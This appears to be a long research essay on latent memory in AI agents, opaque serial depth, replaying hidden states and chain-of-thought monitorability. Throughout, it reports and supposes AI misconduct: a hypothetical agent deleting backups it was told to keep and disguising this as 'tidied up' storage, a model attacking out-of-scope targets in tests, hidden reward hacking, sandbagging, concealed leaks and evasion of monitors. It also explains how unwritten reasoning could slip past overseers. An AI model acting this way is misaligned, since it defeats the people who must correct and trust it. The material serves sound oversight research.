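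Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and feed the hidden state back along with it. They argue that a token is a very narrow channel. Their model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so the choice of one carries less than 17 bits, while the top-layer state behind it consists of 1,536 numbers. The KV cache does preserve intermediate results, but a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it, so it can't return to the bottom for further processing. Their design combines the two with a gate:

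e<sub>t</sub> ⊗ h<sub>t−1</sub> = W<sup>H</sup>h<sub>t−1</sub> ⊙ σ(W<sup>G</sup>e<sub>t</sub>)

Here h<sub>t−1</sub> is the top-layer state from the previous step, and e<sub>t</sub> is the embedding of the token the model sampled from it. The model learns the matrices W<sup>H</sup> and W<sup>G</sup> in training, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The hidden state supplies the content of the new input, and the token determines what share of each element passes through. The researchers chose this form because they suspected a model given a simple sum of the two would learn to ignore the hidden state, although a small test of the sum did not show this.

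Suppose the cloud-bill agent writes "Next" on Wednesday, and the state that produced the word also contains a half-formed preference for deleting the snapshots. A standard transformer feeds only the word back into its bottom layer, while a full-bandwidth transformer can also feed back the preference, even though the engineer still sees only "Next".

Feedback makes training harder, because each position can't be computed until the one before it has been. Wang, Cai and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model, shifting the resulting states one position to the right, combining them with the token embeddings, and running the text through again. In their main runs, 75% of training used a single ordinary pass. When the remainder used only two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer horizons. Using three passes for 3% of batches kept it stable over far longer horizons.

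A stable feedback path doesn't necessarily preserve information for long. Training with three passes covers a horizon of only two tokens, so it does little to directly teach the network to carry an objective through feedback alone for a thousand steps. Over longer distances, information can also travel through the KV cache.

The researchers trained full-bandwidth models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and report that these match or approach standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. After further training to follow instructions, one model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 71.0% with feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Standard models trained on 400 billion and a trillion tokens scored 68.4% and 70.1%. On the harder MATH-500, the full-bandwidth model scored 45.4% with feedback, while the standard model trained on equal data scored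 46.4%. The full-bandwidth model beat that score only when it also processed the prompt twice.

With the extra passes, training that model took as much computation as a single-pass run on 512 billion tokens, so the comparison shows a saving in data more clearly than a saving in computation. The overhead during generation is less than 1% per token. The researchers did not test models above 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

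Coconut's latent mode leaves no written record for an overseer to read, while a full-bandwidth transformer still produces a token at every step. In a standard transformer, a chain of computation longer than one pass through the layers has to go through a written token. The full-bandwidth transformer's feedback lets the chain continue alongside the tokens for the whole output. Wang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a model harder to monitor through its chain of thought, and suggest that future monitors could read the hidden states directly.

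### Overwriting a state or keeping every state

The difference between a fixed-size state and a cache matters most for an instruction that is irrelevant for a long time and then suddenly decisive. In a state-space model, what remains at step t of an input from step s is:

A<sub>t</sub> A<sub>t−1</sub> … A<sub>s+1</sub> B<sub>s</sub> x<sub>s</sub>

Each token after the instruction contributes one factor to this product. If Tuesday's tokens reduce the state's record of Monday's ban to almost nothing, Wednesday's tokens can't restore it. An LSTM's forget gates have the same effect.

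Attention, the operation a transformer uses to read its cache, instead computes a weighted sum at each step t, Σ<sub>s</sub> α<sub>t,s</sub> v<sub>s</sub>, where v<sub>s</sub> is the value stored for token s. The weight α<sub>t,s</sub> comes from comparing the stored key k<sub>s</sub> with what the model is currently processing, so the model recomputes it at each step. The ban may receive almost no weight while the agent resizes machines on Tuesday, then a large weight when the snapshots come up on Wednesday.

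A network with a fixed-size state must choose what to keep as information arrives, while one with a cache can choose what to use when the information is needed. Gu and Dao describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness. Attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context. A recurrent model is efficient because its state is finite, but its effectiveness depends on how well that state compresses the context. However the network is trained, a state of b bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>b</sup> histories.

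The full-bandwidth transformer has a recurrent update but keeps the cache. Wang, Cai and colleagues stress that it has no "mutable register", because each past state remains available after the next one arrives.

An instruction may stay in the cache and still fail to steer the agent. Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions less and less over a conversation, even though they remained in its context throughout. Many caches are also incomplete. In the full-bandwidth model, most layers attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, while every sixth layer attends to the full context. Many language models that use Mamba-style layers combine them with ordinary transformer layers, so one model may hold the same prohibition both in a cache and in a state that gets overwritten. If the prohibition fades from one, it may remain in the other.

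### Generated, reused and transformed memory

Researchers who build agents tend to sort latent memory by where it comes from. Hu and colleagues distinguish three origins:

- **Generated** memory consists of new vectors that a model or an added module produces to stand in for a longer input. For example, the Gist method trains a language model to condense a long prompt into a few special tokens. Generating the vectors can lose information, and errors can build up as the agent repeatedly reads and rewrites them.
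- **Reused** memory carries earlier activations forward unchanged. Memorizing Transformers, for example, store past keys and values and search them for the closest matches to the current input. Nothing is lost to compression, but the store grows quickly and the result depends on how well the search works.
- **Transformed** memory is an existing state that software has pruned, merged or compressed. Scissorhands, for example, drops cache entries with low attention scores when space runs out. The result is smaller, but harder to interpret or check than the original cache.

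Pruning by attention score could discard information the agent needs later, as overwriting a state can. The ban would probably score low on Tuesday, when nothing the agent does concerns backups. If the software drops the ban's entries then, the model can't attend to them on Wednesday.

The categories fit add-on memory systems better than network architectures. Memory tokens fit best under generated memory. Hu and colleagues place recurrent hidden states under reuse, but a recurrent network also transforms its state at every step. The categories also don't show whether any text accompanies the vectors, which an overseer would most want to know.

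Titans, which Hu and colleagues include under generated memory, is a borderline case. It compresses information from a long input into the weights of a small network inside the model, updating them as the model runs. Hu and colleagues count it as latent memory because the small network supplies vectors to the rest of the model, but the information itself is stored in weights.

The earlier tests for telling an objective from a disposition assumed that weights stay fixed during a job, but a Titans-style agent's weights can change. If an engineer cleared such an agent's notes and cache and it still refused to delete backups, the cause might be its original training, or the weights might have absorbed Monday's instruction. To tell these apart, the engineer would also have to restore the weights to their values from before the job.

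The table compares the designs when someone keeps an ordinary log of the text that goes in and comes out.

| Design | Carrier | Lifetime | Parallel text record |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Cell values and hidden state of fixed size | Until gates overwrite it or the software resets it | Inputs and outputs, where these are text |
| State-space model | State of fixed size in each layer | Until later tokens shrink or replace it | Inputs and outputs, where these are text |
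| Memory tokens | A few vectors passed between segments | Rewritten once per segment | The segments, but not what the memory kept from them |
| KV cache, unchanged prefix | A key and a value per token and layer | Until the server deletes it, after which it can be rebuilt | Complete, since the text determines the cache |
| KV cache, moved to a new context | The same vectors in different surroundings | As long as the harness stores them | The cached passage, but perhaps not its original context |
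| Coconut | Hidden states in place of written tokens | The rest of the run | None for the latent steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Top-layer state combined with each token | One step directly, longer through the cache | One token per step, which conveys only part of the state |
| Weights updated while running | Weights of a small network inside the model | Until later updates or a reset | Inputs and outputs, but not what the weights absorbed |

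## Can a latent state be reconstructed from the log?

Suppose the cloud-bill agent deletes the snapshots on Wednesday, and the engineer wants to know what state it was in at that moment. If the agent kept its objective in text, the engineer can open the log and read the context the model received. If it kept the objective in latent state, the log contains only the input and output text, but the engineer may still be able to recover the vectors by replay, which means running the same weights again on that text.

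A latent state is *reproducible* if replaying the log gives back the same vectors, even if nobody understands how the agent arrived at them. It is *understood*, in a limited sense, if each stage of the computation behind it passes through something people can read.

A Mamba language model computes its state from the tokens it has processed, so anyone with the weights and the tokens can recompute the state at any point. In principle the same is true of Coconut, which feeds hidden states back in place of written reasoning. Its latent mode involves no random choice of tokens, so each continuous thought depends only on the weights, the text and the earlier thoughts. But replaying the steps produces only vectors, with no written record of what the thoughts contained.

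Both states are therefore functions of logged text, but they are computed from it differently. Each update to a Mamba state takes in a token that a person can read, whereas each Coconut thought after the first takes the model's own previous thought as its newest input. If the agent dropped the ban on deleting backups at the fortieth of a hundred latent steps, the log would show the instruction before the first step and the deletion command after the last, but nothing in between.

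### What replay needs

To recover a state exactly, the engineer needs all of the following:

- The weights the agent ran on at the time. A newer version of the model would compute different vectors from the same text. With a Titans-style agent, the engineer also needs the weights from before the job.
- Every input, complete and in order. This includes the system instruction, the tool results, anything else the harness added, and settings such as the number of latent steps.
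- The tokens the model chose. Sampling is partly random, so a second run could pick a different word and diverge from there. Feeding in the recorded tokens prevents this.
- Arithmetic that gives the same result twice. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a server is processing together.
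- Every earlier write to memory. If the agent began Wednesday with vectors it had stored on Tuesday, Wednesday's text is not enough. The engineer needs either a copy of those vectors or the records of every session that contributed to them.

Wang, Cai and colleagues measured how well replay works for their full-bandwidth transformer, which combines each new token with the hidden state from the previous step. Running the logged text through the network in the ordinary way does not rebuild the original KV cache, because the hidden states that shaped it are not in the text. Recomputing those states one token at a time would work but be slow, so they used the same kind of repeated parallel passes as in training.

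The researchers tested this on four answers to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens each. After three passes, the rebuilt keys differed from the originals by 1.17% and the values by 1.22%. The rebuilt cache gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions, disagreeing at about two out of roughly 1,700. A fourth pass reduced the errors to 1.08% and 1.09%, and further passes barely helped. Most of the remaining error seems to come from rounding, because the keys still differed by 0.99% and the values by 0.95% even when the researchers supplied the hidden states recorded during the original run.

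These were short answers from a small model that always chose the most likely token, and an agent's log is far longer. In this design, though, the recorded tokens help keep a replay close to the original run, because each one enters the computation exactly as it did the first time. A replay of continuous thoughts lacks this correction, so a rounding difference in the first thought carries into the second. Whether that difference shrinks or grows over a thousand thoughts depends on the network.

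Engineers could avoid this problem by saving the states. One feedback state in the full-bandwidth model takes about 3 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a million steps would need about 3 gigabytes. The engineer could then take the agent's full state from just before the deletion, saved or recomputed, run probes on it, edit it, and restart the agent to see whether it deletes the snapshots again. The engineer would still have no written record of the reasoning that produced that state.

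### Measuring computation that bypasses text

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much reasoning an AI design could do without writing it down. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through an interpretable step such as written text.

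To define length, the Google DeepMind researchers treat a network as a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the circuit can add them in four pairs, then add those sums in two pairs, then add the last two. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of about log<sub>2</sub> n. Depth therefore counts how many operations have to happen one after another, regardless of how many happen side by side.

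Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f<sub>θ</sub>) = min<sub>C</sub> max<sub>P</sub> Length(P)

C ranges over circuits that compute the network's function f<sub>θ</sub>, and P over the paths through each circuit. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any function. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and published figures are bounds of this kind.

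The last step is to mark the points in the computation that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked points.

The measure matters because some problems seem to require many steps in sequence, however much computation runs in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, these problems include planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions over many steps when outcomes are uncertain. A network with little depth between tokens should therefore struggle to work out a long plan without writing some of it down.

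### How depth grows in four designs

L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the width (the number of values in each activation vector).

In a transformer, each layer sums D numbers at a time, which takes a depth of order log D. Attention also sums over up to T tokens, which adds a depth of order log T. The L layers run in sequence, so the total depth is of order L(log T + log D). The count restarts after the model writes each token.

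In a recurrent network, the hidden state passes from one token to the next without becoming text. A chain of computation that isn't written out can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but never back down. With L layers and T tokens, it can take at most L steps up and T steps across. Each step has a depth of order log D, so the total depth is at most of order (L + T) log D. Writing tokens along the way doesn't break the chain, because the hidden state bypasses them.

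With continuous thoughts, the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer, so the chain can go through all L layers again at every latent step. If there are T<sub>cot</sub> such steps, the depth is of order L T<sub>cot</sub>(log T + log D). Depth therefore grows with the product of the number of layers and the number of steps, whereas in a recurrent network it grows with their sum.

The fourth design gives a model a persistent memory of unreadable vectors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call black-box memory. Suppose each call reads vectors from the memory, processes them with depth d, and writes new ones back. The first call can store a vector of depth d, the second can build on it and store one of depth 2d, and after n calls the memory may hold one of depth n × d. L, T and D determine d but don't limit n, which depends on how long people keep using the agent, so no formula in layers,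 tokens and width can bound the depth. Counting calls or memory writes would give a bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to offer any assurance.

| Design | Where an unwritten chain can go | Order of growth | Effect of doubling the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Up through the layers, once | L(log T + log D) | Very small increase |
| Recurrent network | Up, or across to the next token | (L + T) log D | Nearly doubles when T is much larger than L |
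| Continuous thoughts | Up, across and back down | L T<sub>cot</sub>(log T + log D) | At least doubles |
| Black-box memory | Through memory into later calls | No bound in L, T and D | Depends on the number of calls |

If the persistent memory holds readable text instead, each read breaks the chain, so the depth stays the same as for a single call.

### A worked example

Gemma 3 1B is a small open model from Google with 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 169 for each. The other four cover the whole context and have a depth of 151 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> T each. The operations before and after the layers add 48:

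22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> T

At the model's maximum context of 32,768 tokens, log<sub>2</sub> T is 15, so the upper bound is 4,490. Doubling the context would raise the bound by only 8. Gemma 3 27B, which has about 27 times as many parameters, has a bound of 11,662, which is 2.6 times as high.

Suppose someone retrains Gemma 3 1B to take 1,000 continuous thoughts without writing anything. Each thought adds at most one full pass through the network, so the bound rises to about 1,000 × 4,490, or 4.5 million. That is 385 times the bound for Gemma 3 27B in its ordinary form.

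The totals depend on how one draws the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to calculate bounds automatically, which gives 5,728 for the same model because it misses some shortcuts. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, gets 1,954 by letting a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several. On that count, 1,000 latent steps give a depth of just under 2 million. The latent version is about 1,000 times as deep as the ordinary one on any of these counts, so ratios between designs are more informative than totals. For the same reason, Redwood suggests that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

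### When does a written step count as interpretable?

All these figures assume that people can interpret written tokens but not latent vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever uses the measure decide what counts as interpretable, and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a step contains. The other is to look at how training shaped the step. The step's words should have roughly their human meanings if training mainly taught the model to imitate human writing, but there is no reason to expect this if training only made the step useful to later steps.

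Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, develop the second approach into Redwood's own version of the measure. A written step breaks the chain only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that step, such as text, code or images.
- It can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as an end-of-text marker.
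- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training does not send correction signals back through the token as if it were an adjustable vector.

The second condition rules out abstract chain of thought, in which a model reasons in extra tokens that training does not tie to human language. The log of such a run would record every reasoning step as a discrete symbol, so the run would be easy to replay, but nobody would know what the symbols meant.

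Without the third condition, engineers could convert a model's activations into long passages of text and back between steps, and then claim that the model reasons in text. The passages might look like English, but training that optimises them to preserve the activations could turn them into an arbitrary code.

These conditions let a company calculate opaque serial depth before it trains a model, using only the architecture, the training recipe and the deployment settings. Redwood wants companies to publish the result. Compaction into written summaries, notes in files and written messages between agents add no depth, so the cloud-bill agent that lost its ban through two compactions has no more depth than a single run of its model at full context. Opaque serial depth does not measure forgetting, though anyone comparing the two summaries could have noticed the missing sentence.

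### Why Mamba adds little depth and memory banks add a lot

Mamba passes an unwritten state from token to token, so the formula for recurrent networks suggests that its depth should grow in proportion to T. However, Sheffield and colleagues put it only moderately above a comparable transformer. The measure uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and Mamba's update has a shallow one because it is linear in the previous state. Writing b<sub>t</sub> for the new input's contribution, B<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub>, two updates in a row give:

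h<sub>1</sub> = A<sub>1</sub>h<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>

h<sub>2</sub> = A<sub>2</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> = (A<sub>2</sub>A<sub>1</sub>)h<sub>0</sub> + (A<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>)

Two successive updates combine into one of the same form, a factor times the old state plus a new term. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, just as it adds eight numbers in three rounds. For 32,768 tokens, each layer needs 15 rounds of merging instead of 32,768 sequential steps. A server may still run Mamba one token at a time, but this computes the same function, so it doesn't raise the circuit depth required.

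An LSTM has no such shortcut in general. Its gates depend on its own previous output, so the network can't compute its update for token 500 until it has processed token 499.

DeltaNet layers also have a linear state update, but merging two updates means multiplying larger matrices, which takes more rounds. Their extra depth still grows only as a power of log T. The open model Kimi K3 uses layers of this type. Redwood Research considers the model's added depth somewhat concerning, though probably less concerning than the same depth from more layers.

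A bank of stored activations can't be simplified in this way. Each time the model reads from the bank, the vectors go through the whole nonlinear network before the model writes anything back, so the depth grows with the longest chain of reads and writes. Sheffield and colleagues also count weights that change during a run as unreadable storage, though they accept that this is debatable. They do not count ordinary training between runs.

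They find memory banks somewhat less concerning than Coconut because the loop is slower, and they discuss an alternative definition that would exempt loops that take only one step a day or a week. This exemption would leave out an important case for objectives that have to last for months. An agent could revise its aims once a day in vectors that nobody can read, and its measured depth would stay low.

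### Does a full-bandwidth transformer add depth?

Wang, Cai and colleagues state that their design adds no asymptotic depth during text generation, while Sheffield and colleagues use it as a leading example of an architecture that could greatly increase depth. Both claims are correct because the two groups measure depth along different chains.

Wang, Cai and colleagues count the whole chain of computation, including the parts that pass through written tokens. An ordinary transformer already feeds each generated token back into its bottom layer, so generating T tokens with L layers creates a chain whose length is of order T × L. Feeding back the hidden state as well lets more information through at each step but does not lengthen the chain.

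Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a readable token. In an ordinary transformer with L layers, this chain is L layers long. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the feedback path carries hidden states forward without turning them into tokens, so the chain can continue across token steps. When the 24-layer model writes a 420-token answer, the chain can therefore be about 10,000 layers long, instead of 24.

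The replay results suggest that the model makes little use of this extra length. Three parallel passes let a hidden state return to the bottom layer only twice, yet they rebuilt the cache for those four maths answers almost as accurately as rounding allowed. A short unwritten chain therefore reproduced nearly everything the long one had computed for those answers. But the model's training did little to teach it longer unwritten computations, and reinforcement learning on long tasks might do more to teach them.

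### What the depth figure leaves out

A model can have low opaque serial depth and still produce text that reveals little. If training gradually garbles its chain of thought, the depth stays the same under Redwood's definition. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible. Under the question-answering test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, the garbled text might no longer count as interpretable, in which case the depth would rise. Conversely, if researchers learned to decode continuous thoughts reliably, those thoughts could pass the question-answering test but would still be opaque under Redwood's definition.

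High depth also doesn't show that a network is hiding anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, repeats a normalisation procedure that contributes 12,200 to its depth. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any significant reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of depth. The measure also doesn't distinguish a group of deeply recurrent models that exchange written messages from a group that exchanges vectors, though the second would be harder to oversee.

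Even where the figure is accurate, it measures how long a computation could go unwritten, not how much an agent could store. Working out a complicated plan may take a long chain of computation, but keeping an objective in force can take very little. An agent could store a vector on Monday that makes it favour savings over backups and read it back unchanged on Wednesday, which would add only about one more pass through the network. Another agent, with a depth of 4.5 million, could be using all of it to find cheaper machines while following the engineer's instructions.

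## Does readable memory reveal the objective an agent is acting on?

The cloud-bill agent keeps its notes in plain English, so the engineer can read every line. The argument that the notes also show what the agent is aiming at has three premises:

1. Only text passes from one call to the next. If two runs of the same weights receive the same new input and pursue different aims, their text must therefore differ.
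2. The text means to the model what it means to a human reader.
3. Someone reads the text and recognises the aim.

If all three hold, the objective is inspectable.

The first premise follows almost entirely from the definition of a call. The aim an agent pursues in a call is a function G(θ, m, x) of the weights θ, the text memory m and the new input x. If two runs share θ and x but have different aims, m must differ. Sampling can also send two runs with identical text in different directions, but each sampled token is text, and it can affect a later call only if the harness passes it on. If an agent also carries latent state s, the function becomes G(θ, m, s, x), and two such agents could have identical notes but different aims.

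A few words of text can greatly change how an agent acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra, a model released in September 2026, difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source projects outside the challenge, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The weights were the same, so the wording accounts for the drop.

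The other two premises are empirical. The second can fail because text can carry meanings that its readers miss. The third can fail even when readers can see the relevant words. In a group of runs where Astra was more likely to go out of bounds, it considered the permitted scope in its chain of thought every time, yet it often went on to attack outside targets. In those cases, a reader who saw the rule in the reasoning and concluded that Astra was following it would have been wrong. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have judged that the rule didn't matter there.

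### Aims that the text need not contain

The argument doesn't cover an aim that training has fixed in the weights. Suppose training has given the cloud-bill model a tendency to make its reports look successful, whatever happens to the bill. Every copy has that tendency, so the first premise doesn't require their notes to differ. The engineer could compare the notes of a hundred copies and find no sign of it. The model might write about the tendency, but it doesn't have to, because the next call uses the same weights.

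Even when an aim does depend on the text, the text may not state it. Some of Menon and colleagues' trading models kept pursuing profit after their instructions had changed to low emissions, so anyone looking for a stated goal would have found the wrong one. In the cloud-bill example, the only clue is that the second summary leaves out a sentence, and a reader who has only that summary has nothing to compare it with.

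The first premise therefore shows only that something in the text affects what the agent does. It gives no reason to expect a reader to find an explanation of the agent's behavior in the text.

### Why hard tasks should leave a written trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect readable memory to reveal more. An ordinary transformer can't extend a chain of computation beyond one pass through its layers without writing a token, so a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

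Korbak and colleagues add that models trained on human text tend to use words much as people do. They call the result the externalized reasoning property, meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, given a limit on what the model can do in one pass, but the readability is a feature of current models and could change.

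Models write down some reasoning out of necessity, because the task is too hard to do without writing, and some out of propensity, when they could have done without writing it. Korbak and colleagues list misbehaving models whose chains of thought included "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", but they say it is unclear how much of this comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because a propensity can disappear if developers reward shorter reasoning or if a model learns that someone is monitoring it, while necessity lasts as long as the task is too hard for the model to do without writing.

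The chain of thought is also worth checking because of how reasoning models are trained. Developers usually reward the final answer and do not grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. However, if users or graders see the reasoning and prefer answers whose reasoning looks good, training still puts some indirect pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good.

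The argument has a gap that matters more for objectives than for plans. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and Korbak and colleagues accept that this part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. The cloud-bill agent might need several pages of comparisons between machines and prices to find another $5,000 of savings, but deciding to ignore the ban takes almost no reasoning, so the model could do it within a single pass. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks do require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open.

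The architectural half also depends on the details of the network. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some versions the loops share one KV cache, so an early loop on one token can use what a late loop computed on the previous token. The model would still need to write tokens to reason at length, but those tokens could be filler. Limiting the number of loops per token would then not limit opaque serial depth over a whole run.

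### Tests of faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that produced the answer. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the model's final answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it. The written reasoning therefore cannot have included everything that determined the answers.

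Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, measured how much a model depends on its chain of thought to produce an answer. In one model family, a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than others ranging from 810 million to 175 billion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether this pattern holds across language models. Its title points to a weakness in the measure. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning will depend little on what it writes, so a low score may reflect ability rather than concealment.

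Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that rewarding models for correct outcomes made their reasoning slightly more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in environments that contained reward hacks, which are illegitimate exploits that earn a high score. The models learned to use the exploits, but in most of these environments they almost never mentioned doing so. This is what one would expect if the aim were in the weights, because a model already trained to take the exploit would not need to work it out in writing.

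These results matter partly because many people assume the opposite. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. It puts the share at 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies to the pessimistic reading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it considers complete faithfulness a very strict standard that most safety work may not need. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, not as the model's account of itself. A developer could then monitor the model if the scratchpad contains enough information, and METR's experiments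 suggest that it might.

Replying to the Anthropic post, a user of the forum LessWrong argues that the hidden reasoning in these tests was minimal, such as noticing a hint or taking a simple exploit, and easily fits into one pass. The user places more hope in cases where a model would have to reason at length, for example about how to act against its developers without getting caught. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Korbak likewise says that researchers focus too much on tasks where the model doesn't need its chain of thought, and that models are often quite faithful on very difficult tasks.

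The reply is persuasive about complicated plans but less reassuring about objectives, because an objective, like a hint, is a small piece of information that can tilt a choice without long reasoning. If a model can follow a hint without mentioning it, it may also be able to favour savings over backups without mentioning that, even when the rest of its reasoning is honest and complete.

### Asking a monitor instead

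Monitorability tests replace the question "Is this reasoning a true account?" with a practical one: can a reader predict something specific about the agent's behaviour? The reader, called a monitor, is usually another language model. OpenAI tested Astra with a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The system card describes three kinds of test, which would look like this for the cloud-bill agent:

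- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint that nobody uses the vol-7 snapshots. The monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the agent's choice.
- **Process.** The researchers pick a task with only a few routes to a solution, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. For the cloud bill, these might be the comparisons that led it to smaller machines.
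- **Outcome-property.** The researchers pick a property of the result that they can check independently, such as whether the agent deleted a backup. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates. The first is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, and the second is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose researchers run 100 agents that have lost the ban and 100 that still follow it. A monitor that identifies 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every agent scores zero because it clears none of the second group. A monitor that guesses by coin flip scores about 0.25.

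Intervention tests are informative only if the intervention changes what the agent does. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks monitorability during training, excludes cases where the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour in less than 5% of instances. It treats monitorability as a property of the model under test, not of the monitor. But researchers always calculate the score with a particular monitor, here mainly Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a better one might recover more from the same text.

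OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the outputs and actions, or everything. Monitors that saw the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only outputs and actions. Longer chains of thought were also generally easier to monitor, as Guan and colleagues had found.

Actions alone are often enough to identify crude misbehaviour, such as a command that deletes a database. They reveal less about intent. OpenAI gives the example of a model that underperforms on purpose. Its poor results look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability, and its reasoning may be the only evidence that distinguishes the two. The engineer has the same difficulty telling a lost ban from a mistaken belief about the snapshots.

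### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's tests, Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, though the gap was smaller for longer chains. A monitor with access to everything also did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths, while one with access only to actions did better.

Most of the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. This made the decline especially large at medium reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons. In several environments, the decline largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, which suggests that Astra still included the evidence when it wrote out its reasoning.

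The gap did not close in two environments. In one, researchers included a patient's opinion in health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of it. The other was a coding environment with impossible tasks. At shorter lengths, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more explicitly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate, but finds Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. An engineer reading "tidied up unused storage" in the cloud-bill agent's notes would face the same difficulty.

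The improvement on actions also needs careful reading, because a higher monitorability score can come from clumsy concealment as well as from openness. In some environments, Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, which OpenAI counts as a real gain. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures by hiding them in a document, and Astra scored better only because its hiding places were more conspicuous.

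If the necessity argument is right, a model should write less as it becomes able to do more in one pass, and Astra fits this. AISI tested Astra on maths competition problems without any written reasoning, and measured the difficulty of each problem by how long it would take a person. Astra solved half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that would take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. If the increase is even partly real, considerably fewer tasks now require a model to reason in text.

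The tests described so far did not encourage Astra to hide anything. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though apparently not on tasks it could solve only by reasoning in writing. That fits the claim in the title of a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

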